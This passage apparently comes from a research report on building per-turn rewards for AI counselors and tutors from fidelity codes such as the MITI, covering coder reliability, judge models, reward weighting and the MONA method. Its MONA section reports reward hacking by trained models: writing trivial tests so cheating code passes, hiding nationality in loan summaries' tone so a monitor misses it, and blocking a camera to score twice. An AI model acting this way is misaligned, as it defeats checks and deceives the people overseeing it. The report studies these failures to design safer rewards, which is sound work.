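Two coders can produce the same totals and still disagree about many individual utterances. For example, if each labels 10 of a counselor's 20 utterances as reflections, and 6 of these are the same, they disagree on 8 of the 20.

| | Second coder: reflection | Second coder: something else |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: reflection | 6 | 4 |
| First coder: something else | 4 | 6 |

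The coders agree perfectly on the session total, at 10 reflections each. On single utterances, they agree on 12 of 20. Chance alone would give 10, so kappa is (.60 − .50) ÷ (1 − .50), or .20. The totals are adequate for a supervisor who wants to know whether a counselor reflects often enough, but a model rewarded utterance by utterance would receive different rewards on 8 of the 20, depending on the coder.

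In *Advancing Methods for Reliably Assessing Motivational Interviewing Fidelity*, Lord, Can and colleagues (2015) measured agreement between coders. Three students with no counseling background applied the MISC to every utterance in recordings from five trials on alcohol and drug use, and all three coded the same 31 sessions. The researchers removed nearly all punctuation from the transcripts so that coders could not identify questions by their question marks. Because coders sometimes split the same speech into different utterances, the researchers calculated kappa in three ways, with broadly similar results.

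Across all codes, kappa was in the good band, largely because of the most common codes, since 82% of what clients said was neutral. For many individual codes, the session ICC was clearly higher than the kappa, most of all for clients' statements of commitment to change, with an ICC of .44 and a kappa of .01. The coders agreed far more on how many commitments a session contained than on where they occurred. Lord and colleagues found the largest gaps between ICC and kappa in the codes that matter most to MI theory, including the kinds of change talk.

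The MITI does not code change talk, so that example does not apply directly to a reward based on counselor codes. But several counselor codes were also rare and unreliable, including warning, confronting and emphasizing the client's control. The coders also agreed with their own earlier coding only a little better than with each other's. Lord and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that the scheme has too many categories for one person to apply consistently. That would be a problem for any reward of this type.

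Agreement on counselor moves can be respectable when coders use a shorter list of codes. In *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025), four university-educated annotators sorted dialogue into 11 MITI categories with a Fleiss' kappa of .60. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from .52 to .75, so it depended a good deal on which two people were coding.

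People agree much less when they judge how good a single reply is than when they label its type. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) asked three people with two years of counseling training to score replies to clients who were arguing against change. The coders scored each reply from 0 to 3 on goal persistence (keeping the conversation on the change the client is considering) and relational attunement (respecting the client's position and autonomy). Kappa between pairs of coders, weighted so that near misses count as partial agreement, averaged .42 for attunement and .13 for persistence. When the researchers sorted replies into four types by whether each score was high or low, Fleiss' kappa for the types was .11.

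Much of the disagreement came from one coder, who gave high persistence scores to replies that pushed the client. The two coders whose scoring was closest to the MITI reached .52 agreement on the four types. One of the three coders worked from a Chinese translation, but the two who read the English agreed no better. Better training would probably help, but all three had more counseling training than the students in most MITI studies, and the trait they disagreed about is close to what the MITI's Cultivating Change Talk score is meant to measure.

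### What noise costs

In *Should We Trust our Judgments about the Proficiency of Motivational Interviewing Counselors?* (2014), Dunn, Darnell and colleagues work out the consequences of using unreliable scores to pass or fail counselors. They point out that Cicchetti had earlier urged researchers to decide how much reliability their own purpose requires, advice that few motivational interviewing studies cite.

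One simulation used 10,000 counselors whose reflection-to-question ratios had the same average (1.71) and spread as those in 441 real sessions. Each counselor had a true score, the one a panel of experts would agree on after debating the case, and an observed score that included coding error. The pass mark was a ratio of 1. With a reliability of .50, 11% of all counselors passed although their true score was too low, compared with 4% at a reliability of .90. The share who failed although their true score was high enough fell only from 3% to 2%, mostly because the average counselor was well above the pass mark.

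Training is more like picking a winner than passing or failing. In a simple version, the model writes 16 replies to the same message, a coder scores them, and training reinforces the one with the highest score. If true quality varies normally among the replies, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. With imperfect scores, the developer sometimes picks the wrong reply, and the gain shrinks by the correlation between observed and true scores, which is the square root of the reliability:

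expected true gain = 1.77 × √reliability

| Reliability | Gain from the best of 16, in standard deviations of true quality |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.77 |
| .90 | 1.68 |
| .50 | 1.25 |
| .13 | 0.64 |

At a reliability of .50, choosing among 16 replies yields about as much as a perfect coder would get from choosing among six. At .13, the figure for a single person scoring goal persistence, it is only slightly better than a perfect choice between two. These losses are real but not ruinous, because even a poor coder picks a better reply than chance would. ("True quality" here means the score that ideal coders would give, which may or may not be what helps the client.)

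Using several coders reduces the noise. If one coder has reliability R, the average of k coders with independent errors has reliability

kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R)

Four coders who each have a reliability of .50 reach .80 when their ratings are combined. If each coder's reliability is .13, it takes about ten coders to reach .60, and ten trained counselors cannot read every reply a model writes in training.

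Noise also hides the connection between scores and client outcomes. The usual correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together:

true r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

In the simple analyses, therapists' competence had a correlation of .17 with client outcomes. If the competence ratings had a reliability of .6 and the outcome measure .8, perfect measurement would have shown .17 ÷ √.48, or about .25. The same correction raises the correlation for complex reflections only from .05 to .07, which is still negligible. The correction also does not account for clients who would have changed anyway. A developer should be careful about claiming the corrected figure, since a reward that still relies on imperfect coders gets only the benefit of the observed one.

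### Judge models as coders

In practice, a language model acting as judge would have to do most of the coding. On tutoring moves, the best recent judges come fairly close to human coders but usually don't match them. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to code 2,140 messages from an AI tutor, after testing it on 155 messages that three people had also coded. The researchers fixed the judge's instructions before the test. The tutor was a different model, so the judge was not coding its own messages.

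The next table shows those results alongside the results for Chen and colleagues' judge, which they compared with the combined verdict of their three counselors.

| What the coders judged | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Students' purposes in seeking help (alpha) | .87 to .93 | .92 |
| Tutor's moves (alpha) | .66 to .69 | .80 |
| Counselor's relational attunement (weighted kappa) | .54 | .42 |
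| Counselor's goal persistence (weighted kappa) | .38 | .13 |

For the tutor's moves, the range shows the judge's agreement with each annotator separately. Agreement was only .47 to .59 for clarifying the task and .72 to .74 for explanation, but at least .76 with every annotator for five other moves. The researchers drew no conclusions about the weak labels. Leaving such labels out is harder in a reward than in a study, because a tutor that is never scored on its explanations is not rewarded for explaining well.

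Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), with a mean kappa of .79 against human labels for tutor moves. However, two annotators produced those human labels by reviewing the model's own labels and confirming or replacing them. People who start from a suggested answer tend to accept some doubtful ones, so .79 is probably too high.

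People and models both find it easier to detect a tutoring move than to grade it. In Thomas and colleagues' study, two experts agreed closely on whether a tutor had praised the student (kappa .92) and whether the student had made a math error (.80). When both saw praise or an error, they agreed on the quality of the praise 78% of the time and on the quality of the tutor's response to the error 72% of the time. Five models, now about two years old, were 94% to 98% accurate at detecting praise. They scored 73% to 77% on grading responses to errors, compared with 57% for guessing, but those scores included some credit for detecting the error. The experts and models also judged whole transcripts, which is easier than grading every reply because a transcript passed if it contained one good example.

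In the MI results in the table, the judge agreed with the counselors' combined verdict better than the counselors agreed with each other, as one would expect if the counselors' individual errors partly cancel out. The judge's attunement scores were also consistent with experts' ratings of sessions. Real therapists' replies averaged 1.56 for attunement in sessions that experts had rated highly and 0.49 in poor sessions. For goal persistence, the averages were 1.66 in the good sessions and 1.95 in the poor ones, so a reward for persistence alone would slightly favor the worse counselors.

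Comparing two replies may be safer than scoring each one. When the judge and the majority of the counselors both had a preference between two replies, they preferred the same one 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Random error and shared bias

Agreement statistics don't show whether errors are random or systematic, and training responds very differently to the two. For example, two judges might look for complex reflections in 100 replies, 50 of which contain one. The first misses 5 reflections and wrongly credits 5 other replies, with no pattern to the mistakes. The second finds all 50 but also credits 10 replies that merely repeat the client's words after "It sounds like". Both judges are right about 90 replies and have a kappa of .80 with the correct codes.

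If a judge makes random errors, rewarding a real reflection 90% of the time and an empty reply 10% of the time, the model still learns to reflect over many turns. Training can fail if the judge always rewards repeating the person's words after "It sounds like" as much as a real reflection. Repeating is easier, so the model can learn to do that instead, and more training makes the problem worse.

Purely random coding errors increase the number of turns needed for training, and the increase is easy to estimate. Suppose half of all turns contain the move and each coder gets any turn wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Two such coders will have a kappa of (1 − 2p)². The gap in average reward between turns with the move and turns without it shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2p, the square root of kappa. The number of turns needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size,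 so training needs roughly 1 ÷ κ times as many turns as it would with perfect coders. That is 1.25 times as many at a kappa of .80 and five times as many at .20. A judge model can code turns cheaply enough to make five times as many affordable.

Bias does not average out this way, and agreement between judge models is a poor test for it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two judge models from different families agreed on the four types of reply with a kappa of .61, but the kappa between the judge and the counselors' majority was only .29. Noise in the counselors' coding explains some of that difference. On attunement, the judges had a kappa of .74 with each other, and by the averaging formula the combined verdict of three counselors should have a reliability of about .69. If all the errors were random, the judge and the counselors should agree at about √(.74 × .69), or .71, but they agreed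 at .54. The two comparisons probably did not use the same replies, so the gap only suggests that judge models share some biases that counselors do not.

Tighter instructions can raise agreement between judges without settling whether their scores are right. At first the two judges often disagreed about whether a reply kept the conversation on change, with a kappa of .33. Chen and colleagues then told them to quote the words that did so, and to withhold the higher scores if there were none, and kappa rose to .60. The new rule makes the score easier to check, which is valuable, but a model in training can also learn from it what to include.

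Cross-checking between models is a sensible way to find unclear definitions, but it misses utterances that every model miscodes in the same way. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a project in which two education experts maintain a list of 29 tutoring moves, and disagreement between models shows where the experts' time is best spent. Errors that all the models share therefore never reach the experts. To find those errors, people have to code a random sample without seeing the models' labels. They also have to repeat this during training, because a phrase like "It sounds like" may be rare in the replies used to test the judge but common in the replies of a model rewarded for it.

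## Turning a coding scheme into a reward for one turn

Coders finish a transcript with a list of labels and four ratings of the whole session. Training requires a single number for each turn, and the coding manuals leave open most of the decisions about how to produce it.

### From a reply to a number

With the MITI's behavior codes, the conversion has five steps:

1. The policy writes a candidate turn, and the judge model receives it along with the change goal and the conversation so far.
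2. The judge splits the turn into utterances.
3. The judge gives each utterance one code or none.
4. A formula turns the codes into a number.
5. The training algorithm makes the turn more likely if the number is high and less likely if it is low.

The judge needs the earlier conversation because some codes depend on it. Advice can count as Persuade with Permission if the client asked for it earlier, and Moyers and colleagues say that an affirmation usually stops receiving its code after the counselor has used it two or three times. The judge also needs the option to assign no code, because otherwise a model could gain or lose reward for a greeting. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), GPT-5.2 labels each utterance with a MITI code or with "No Code".

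The general formula for the fourth step is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁(c)·n₁ + w₂(c)·n₂ + … + w₁₀(c)·n₁₀

Here c is the conversation so far, n₁ is 1 if the turn earns the first code and 0 if it doesn't, and w₁(c) is the number of points that code is worth at this moment. The weights can be the same in every conversation or vary with what the client has just said.

Ray, the client who drinks four beers most nights, has just said that he lasted four days last year and asked what the counselor thinks he should do. To show how much the weights matter, the table scores four candidate replies with two invented sets of weights. Both sets give 1 point for Affirm, −3 for Confront, and 0 for Question and Persuade with Permission. The first gives 2 points each for Emphasizing Autonomy and Complex Reflection, while the second gives 1 for Emphasizing Autonomy and 3 for Complex Reflection.

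| Candidate reply | Codes | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You got through four days with no help at all. That took determination. I would keep two nights a week free of beer. The choice is yours, though." | Affirm, Persuade with Permission, Emphasizing Autonomy | 3 | 2 |
| "You want this attempt to end differently from the last one." | Complex Reflection | 2 | 3 |
| "What happened on the fifth day?" | Question | 0 | 0 |
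| "Four days? You can't have been trying very hard." | Confront | −3 | −3 |

A common training method compares each reply's reward with its group's average, which is 0.5 under both sets of weights. It makes replies above the average more likely and replies below it less likely. *TACT* describes a tutor trained with group comparisons of this sort. With the first weights, the model learns mainly to answer Ray's question, and with the second it learns mainly to reflect the question back to him. Only differences within the group affect training, so if all four replies had ended with a question, the weight on Question would have had no effect.

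### Where the weights come from

The MITI does not weight its codes. Its total for MI-adherent behavior counts three codes equally, but the manual does not suggest that an extra Affirm makes up for a missing Emphasizing Autonomy. Coders follow a set order when they are unsure which of the three codes applies, but that order could justify making Emphasizing Autonomy worth twice as much as Affirm or ten times as much equally well.

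Correlations from outcome studies suggest which weights should be negative, but they are small and describe whole sessions, so a developer can't use them to determine the value of one reflection.

Weights that depend on context are more realistic but harder to justify. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI health coach with a judge model that first sorts the client's last message into one of five states, such as engaged, ambivalent or emotional. A question that invites the client's reasons for change can score 5 with an engaged client, but scores 1 or 2 with an emotional one, because the coach should acknowledge the feeling first. The judge also labels each sentence of the coach's reply with one of 17 functions, so a full table of weights would need 85 entries, and nobody has the evidence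 to fill it in. Long and colleagues instead gave the judge six written rules and had it explain each score before assigning it.

They also did not add up the judge's three scores, for cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk and empathy, because they found no principled basis in the clinical literature for weighting them. They prefer one reply to another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. A reply scoring 4, 4 and 3 beats one scoring 3, 4 and 3, but there is no preference between a reply scoring 5, 3 and 4 and one scoring 3, 4 and 4. The scores they compare include discounted credit for the coach's later turns, so the reward is not strictly for one turn. This method avoids arbitrary weights but wastes some data. Each round of training produced roughly 50 to 70 preferences out of a possible 90.

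*PEARL* (2026), on training tutors, warns that averaging scores lets those that vary most dominate training. Suppose a judge scores candidate replies for clarity and empathy, and the standard deviation across candidates is about 0.2 points for clarity and 1 point for empathy. If the two scores are independent, empathy accounts for about 96% of the variance in the average, although the developer meant them to count equally. The reward in *MIThinker* (2026) is an unweighted sum of three scores for the reasoning a counselor model produces before it replies. One is a point for using the required format. Once the model always uses that format, every candidate gets the point, so it no longer affects training.

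### Why session scores do not divide into turns

The reflection-to-question ratio shows the problem with rewarding each turn by how much it raises the MITI's summary scores. Suppose a counselor has made 8 reflections and asked 6 questions, for a ratio of 1.33.

| Next turn | New ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A reflection alone | 9 ÷ 6 = 1.50 | +0.17 |
| A question alone | 8 ÷ 7 = 1.14 | −0.19 |
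| A reflection, then a question | 9 ÷ 7 = 1.29 | −0.05 |

The last turn loses points, though it may be the best of the three. Long and colleagues recommend that order to their coach when a reply contains both a reflection and a question, with no more than one question. Adding one of each moves the ratio of reflections to questions toward 1, so this turn lowers the counselor's ratio whenever it is above 1. Because the MITI counts at most one question and one reflection per volley, a chatbot that ends every turn with a question can never exceed 1:1, the threshold for fair practice. To reach 2:1, it would have to leave the question out of at least half of its turns.

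The reward also depends on when the turn happens. After one reflection and one question, another reflection raises the ratio by a full point. After 30 reflections and 20 questions, the same reflection raises it by 0.05. If the developer instead rewards only reaching the good threshold, the counselor with 8 reflections and 6 questions needs four more reflections without asking another question, and the fourth receives all the credit.

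A single turn can also raise one summary score and lower another. If 4 of the 8 reflections were complex, adding a simple reflection improves the reflection-to-question ratio but lowers the share of complex reflections from 50% to 44%. A supervisor reviewing the whole session can see that the counselor used both kinds sensibly, but a reward based on the change in each score would be negative for an ordinary simple reflection on one measure and positive on the other.

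Another option is to score the full conversation at the end instead of scoring individual turns, as *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) does for a tutor. This avoids dividing the score among turns, but good and bad turns then get the same credit, and the training is no longer myopic.

### Long turns and short turns

The MITI assigns each type of code at most once per volley, so a counselor who makes three complex reflections in one turn earns one code, rather than the three they would earn by spreading them over three turns. In a reward, this limit stops a model from collecting points by repeating the same type of move within a reply.

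A weighted sum doesn't stop a model from doing a little of everything. If Seeking Collaboration is worth 1 point in the first set of weights above, a turn that contains a complex reflection, an affirmation, a request for agreement and a reminder of the client's autonomy earns 6 points, while a turn that contains only the reflection earns 2. In a real session this advantage is limited because the segment lasts 20 minutes and longer turns leave time for fewer of them, but a reward for one turn has no such limit. The developer could divide the score by the number of utterances, which would bring the long turn down to 1.5 and leave the short one at 2, but a friendly greeting would then lower the score.

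The limit applies to bad practice too, so after the first Persuade in a turn, further persuasion adds no penalty. If one utterance contains persuasion both with and without permission, coders assign only Persuade with Permission. Moyers and colleagues tell coders to correct for this by lowering the Partnership score, for instance when a counselor asks permission in a perfunctory way, or gets permission to discuss drinking and then gives advice about everything else. A reward that uses only the behavior counts omits this correction.

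### Global scores

A developer can't recover the correction by asking a judge to give each turn a global score, because the definitions describe patterns over time. A 5 for Cultivating Change Talk describes a counselor who shapes the client's language "over a series of exchanges" and rarely misses a chance to build on it, and a single turn can't show either. Softening Sustain Talk is worse, since counselors get the benefit of the doubt when the client offers no sustain talk, so a question like "How was your week?" could earn a high score. Asking how much each turn changes the session's global score wouldn't help either, because most turns would leave a whole-number rating unchanged.

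*Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) describes a practice system for human counselors that follows this distinction. One language model assigns behavior codes to each of the trainee's messages during the session, and another gives the global scores only after the session ends. Two of the researchers rated 20 outputs from each of the system's six components. The global scores had the lowest average quality, 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the behavior codes.

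Long and colleagues wanted turn-level scores, so they rewrote the MITI scales. A 3 now means neutral practice and a 2 means a definite clinical error. Softening Sustain Talk became a measure of emotional safety that applies to every turn, with a 3 when the client has shown neither resistance nor strong feeling. They narrowed Empathy to accurate listening, so unsolicited advice no longer lowers the score. A reply that would suit any client can't score above 3 on any scale. These changes are sensible, but they create a new instrument that shares some names with the MITI, and studies of MITI scores provide little evidence about whether the new one predicts anything.

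### Four forms of reward

One option is to add up points for codes. A judge could also rate the whole turn in context, choose between two candidate turns, or check whether a turn meets minimum requirements, known as gates.

| Reward | Expert knowledge it uses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Points for codes | Definitions of the moves, plus a view of what each is worth | Transcripts coded by people, to test the judge, and some basis for the weights |
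| Rating of the whole turn | Overall judgment of a reply, including its timing and tact | Replies that experts have rated in context, or a written rubric and enough rated replies to test a judge |
| Preference between two turns | The same judgment, but only about which reply is better | Pairs of replies to the same conversation, with a choice for each pair |
| Pass-or-fail gates | Knowledge of what a practitioner should never do | Clear cases and near misses on both sides of the line |

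Points are attractive mainly because anyone can see why a turn got its score, but their main weakness is that good codes can offset bad ones. Under the first weights, with Persuade at −2, a turn that lectures the client about their liver but also includes a complex reflection, an affirmation and a reminder of autonomy scores 3, more than a good reflection alone.

A judge that rates the whole turn can notice that the lecture spoils the rest. But the weights are then implicit in the judge's instructions and habits, where they are harder to inspect. Human ratings are also a shaky standard here, because the trained counselors in Chen and colleagues' study showed little agreement when they rated goal persistence in single replies.

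Preferences are easier to collect and have a convenient mathematical form. The standard model turns the difference between two replies' rewards into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. A developer can fit the rewards to thousands of choices without deciding how many points a reflection is worth. The same method could find the code weights that best reproduce experts' choices.

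Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) show in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills* how such data can come from ratings. Four language models replied to each of about 26,000 messages from people seeking help, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles drawn up with professors of social work and psychiatry. The researchers averaged the seven scores and kept pairs whose averages differed by at least one point, leaving 34,329 training pairs. Two therapists checked 200 pairs; one agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 184 and the other on 170. This agreement is encouraging, but the one-point cutoff had already removed the close calls. Each reply also answered a single message, so the data can't show whether a reply suits the conversation that came before it.

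Pairs of replies become harder to judge as a model improves. Long and colleagues took the 20 pairs with the largest score differences from each of four training rounds and had an MI practitioner judge them without knowing which reply the judge model had chosen. The practitioner agreed with the judge model on 18 pairs from round 3, but only 13 from round 9 and 15 from round 12. They think this is because early pairs often contain an obvious mistake, whereas later ones differ in subtler ways. Testing the judge model at the start of training would therefore overstate how good its later preferences are.

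The pairs also need to include the model's own mistakes. When Chen and colleagues trained models only against scripted bad replies, the models learned to tell good replies from bad ones but didn't change what they wrote, because they already avoided the scripted mistakes. The mix of bad replies also affects how much each kind of failure counts in training, even when the formula contains no weight for it. Chen and colleagues paired the same preferred replies with different mixes of two kinds of rejected replies, ones that confronted the client and ones that gave up on the subject of change. Changing the mix changed what the models learned.

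A gate needs no weight, because a turn that fails it gets a fixed penalty regardless of what else it does well. Macina and colleagues use two gates for their math tutor. One penalizes incorrect statements to the student, and the other penalizes handing over the solution. They apply the gates to a whole dialogue, but a developer could apply similar ones to each turn. Their learning reward alone was not enough to discourage handing over the solution. A version trained without the gates did so in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% for the version trained with them, and the simulated student's measured gain was about the same. The same gate settings worked for four model sizes.

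A gate still depends on how experts define the forbidden move. Macina and colleagues also count a tutor as handing over the solution if only trivial work is left, and a judge would have to decide whether asking Maya "So 13 plus 7 is?" leaves only trivial work. In counseling, Confront and Persuade are the natural moves to gate, but coders disagree about mild cases, and one wrong label removes the reward for the whole turn. Gates also can't rank two acceptable replies, so they work best alongside another reward. *TACT* combines a judge's score with terms that encourage particular strategies and penalties for giving away answers.

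### Scoring the practitioner or the reply

All four forms can score the counselor's turn as soon as it is written. A developer could instead wait for the client's next reply and reward the counselor if that reply contains change talk. This method needs no weights for the counselor's moves, and it can reflect things the codes miss. When the counselor told Denise what she wouldn't do, her next remark would probably have shown what the counselor's turn accomplished better than the Complex Reflection code did.

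But a client who is ready to quit may produce change talk whatever the counselor says, so a fair comparison needs the same client to answer several candidate turns at the same point in the conversation. Only a simulated client can do this. Long and colleagues sampled three simulated client replies to each candidate turn but gave the replies no reward of their own. A reply affects the coach's training only through the scores of the coach's later turns.

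The next reply can also be a poor guide to what the person is learning. If the tutor asks Maya what 13 plus 7 is, she will almost certainly answer correctly. If the tutor asks how she got from 13 to 6, she will probably explain a mistake, which is more useful to the tutor and perhaps to her. A reward for correct replies favors the easier question. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) limits this problem by combining a prediction of whether the student will answer correctly with a rubric for the tutor's turn. The researchers found that adding a small amount of either signal may help with the other.

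*DeepSAGE* (2026) makes a similar compromise for cognitive-behavioral counseling, weighting the quality of the counselor's reply against how much the client discloses. Part of the quality score is the probability that the client's message logically implies the counselor's reply. Repeating the client's words should therefore score very well, and a complex reflection should score worse because it adds something the client didn't say.

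Rewarding the client's reply brings back the difficulty that expert coding was meant to avoid, because the model can now earn more by influencing the person who produces the score, though only within one exchange. A model could easily do this with change talk. Under the MISC, a client who rates their readiness at 6 out of 10 has produced change talk, so asking for a rating will often be enough. Advice can draw it out too. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* compares AI counselors with professionals and finds that change talk in the professionals' sessions tended to come from clients' own reflection, while two of the AI systems tended to lead with advice. A plain count treats both kinds of change talk alike. To reward only the kind that professionals elicit, a developer would also have to code the counselor's preceding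 turn.

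## How a one-turn reward can encode later effects

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the Google DeepMind method from the background section, is the most developed attempt to make a one-turn reward account for later effects. Farquhar and colleagues had in mind future AI agents whose plans people cannot follow, but a reward for fidelity codes has much the same structure.

### Where the foresight comes from

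Ordinary training reinforces a turn by its whole return, which includes the discounted rewards of later turns, and myopic training reinforces it by r(t) alone. MONA keeps r(t) and adds an approval score:

MONA objective at turn t = r(t) + a(t)

Here a(t) is the overseer's estimate of how much the turn improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. Ordinary training can teach any plan that earns reward, including one that nobody understands, while MONA encourages a plan only to the extent that the overseer can see how each step helps.

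MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as hacking in which at least two steps are each necessary for the high return and none is sufficient alone. They use a causal diagram to prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits the incentive to the current state and reward. The current reward includes the overseer's approval, so an agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

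### Three tests of the method

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which an agent can earn more reward by cheating over several steps. In two of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash works in two steps. The researchers gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards for each step, and the methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

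In the programming environment, the model writes ten test cases for a problem, then writes code and earns reward when the code passes those tests. Another model checks that each test is valid and correct, but not that the tests cover the problem. One problem asks for a function that reports whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, each test can be correct, but a program that always answers "True" passes them all. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to write easy tests of this kind, so their measured reward was high but their code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA models had lower measured reward but wrote better code.

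In the loan environment, the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described one Welsh teacher's income and expenses as "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The monitor rarely penalized these rewrites. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

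The loan result resembles the worry about counselors, because in both a harmless-looking first turn matters because of what it makes possible later. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the model still hid it. They suspect its earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third environment is the toy world with the camera. An agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The further ahead the agent optimized, the more likely it was to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent had to optimize further ahead to finish the task, although some horizons still gave good performance without cheating. Fidelity codes are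 noisy too, and a developer who compensated by counting a few later rewards would give up some of the protection against cheating.

### Limits and later work

MONA cannot stop cheating within a single step, such as flattery, and in the programming environment the model could still write code that looks up the expected outputs. MONA also removes only the training incentive for multi-step plans, so a model might still pursue one because of something it learned elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as an overseer can judge accurately. For a chatbot, the natural step is one reply. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring and fixing bad behavior was enough.

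Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the method as one way to limit how hard a system optimizes. It acknowledges that the method lowers performance and warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback, though with much less scope to do so.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by Nathan Heath, is the most relevant follow-up for a coding scheme because it tests learned overseers. A judge model that applies the MITI is also a learned overseer. Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera environment with classifiers trained on examples. The approval for an action was the predicted probability of intended behavior minus the predicted probability of cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with exact approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared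 with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat. The result therefore shows only that the overseer's quality can limit what the agent learns, not that learned approval is safe.

### Approval written in advance

Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from people's scores, a model trained to predict those scores, an AI judge or a hand-written reward function. A coding scheme belongs with the hand-written functions because its designers judged a category of turns, years before the conversation, rather than the particular turn being scored.

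The main loss is the judgment of someone who can look at the case and foresee a reply's later effects. A teacher reading along would approve of a reply that addressed Maya's repeated mistake, while PIVOT labels only the type of reply. An overseer can also spend as much effort on a case as it deserves. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could even come from prediction markets or whole research projects, since training can wait for the answer.

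In return, a developer gets consistency and public rules. Two teachers may disagree about whether a question was well timed, and one teacher may judge it differently on Friday than on Monday. A written code does not remove such disagreement, as the reliability studies found, but it narrows what people can disagree about. Anyone can read the MITI manual and object to a rule before a developer trains a model on it. A code is also harder to talk round than a person. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer judges it can make single-step hacking more likely, and a MITI coder scores only what the counselor said to the client. (A model can still learn to exploit the mistakes of the judge that applies the code.)

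Approval becomes riskier the more closely it follows the results the model actually gets. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range that starts with an overseer who predicts how they would finish the task themselves from this point, followed by one who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Approval based on playing out the rest of the task in a simulator is riskier, and playing it out in the real world amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

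A coding scheme is near the safe end because it is based on evidence from other counselors' clients. A developer could easily lose this advantage by adjusting the weights on its codes every month to match how the model's own clients fared. Each round of training would still be myopic, but over many rounds the developer would select whatever worked on those clients, whether or not anyone understood why.

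### Three replies to one student

The student with the fraction problems types "answer?" again. The tutor can tell the student the answer, prompt by asking what they would do first with the two denominators, or pressure them by saying that students who need help with a problem this easy usually fail the course. Suppose the student rates the tutor from 0 to 1 right after the reply and again a few turns later, and the code gives a point only for prompting.

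| Reply | Rating now | Rating later | Sum | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Prompt | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Pressure | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but each has a plausible explanation. Giving the answer pleases the student, but they get stuck again on the next problem. Prompting annoys them a little but helps later. Pressure makes them work out of fear, and when they finally get a problem right, they rate the tutor highly out of relief. Nobody running a school would want this, but the ratings do not measure the fear.

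Myopic training on ratings leads the model to choose telling, because telling has the highest immediate rating, 0.9. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticizes current training methods for relying on immediate ratings. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for people's well-being, argues that preference labels from single sessions reinforce agreement and validation even at the expense of longer-term outcomes.

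Training on the sum of the two ratings favors pressuring. With a discount factor γ, pressuring scores 0.6 + 0.9γ and telling scores 0.9 + 0.2γ, so pressuring scores higher once γ is above about 0.43. No value of γ makes prompting the best choice, because pressuring has a higher rating than prompting both now and later. In this example, the developer can't solve the problem by changing the horizon, because the later rating measures the wrong thing and a longer horizon only gives it more weight.

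A tutor trained myopically on the code learns to prompt, because the code reflects what teachers have learned from other students. A sensible code would also subtract points for pressure, just as Confront counts as poor practice in the MITI, so that a tutor that can't find a good prompt at least doesn't pressure the student.

### The student who is stuck

Suppose a second student has never learned to add fractions and has already said twice that they have no idea where to start. The right reply is to tell them how to solve this problem, explaining each step. The student would rate that 0.9 now and 0.8 later. They would rate another prompt 0.2 and 0.1, and would rate pressure lower than telling at both times. Myopic training on ratings and training on the sum of the current and later ratings would both favor telling. The code still gives a point for prompting and nothing for telling.

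This is the assistance dilemma again. For this student, the code does worse than the thumbs-up button it was supposed to improve on. Because the error is systematic, more training makes it worse.

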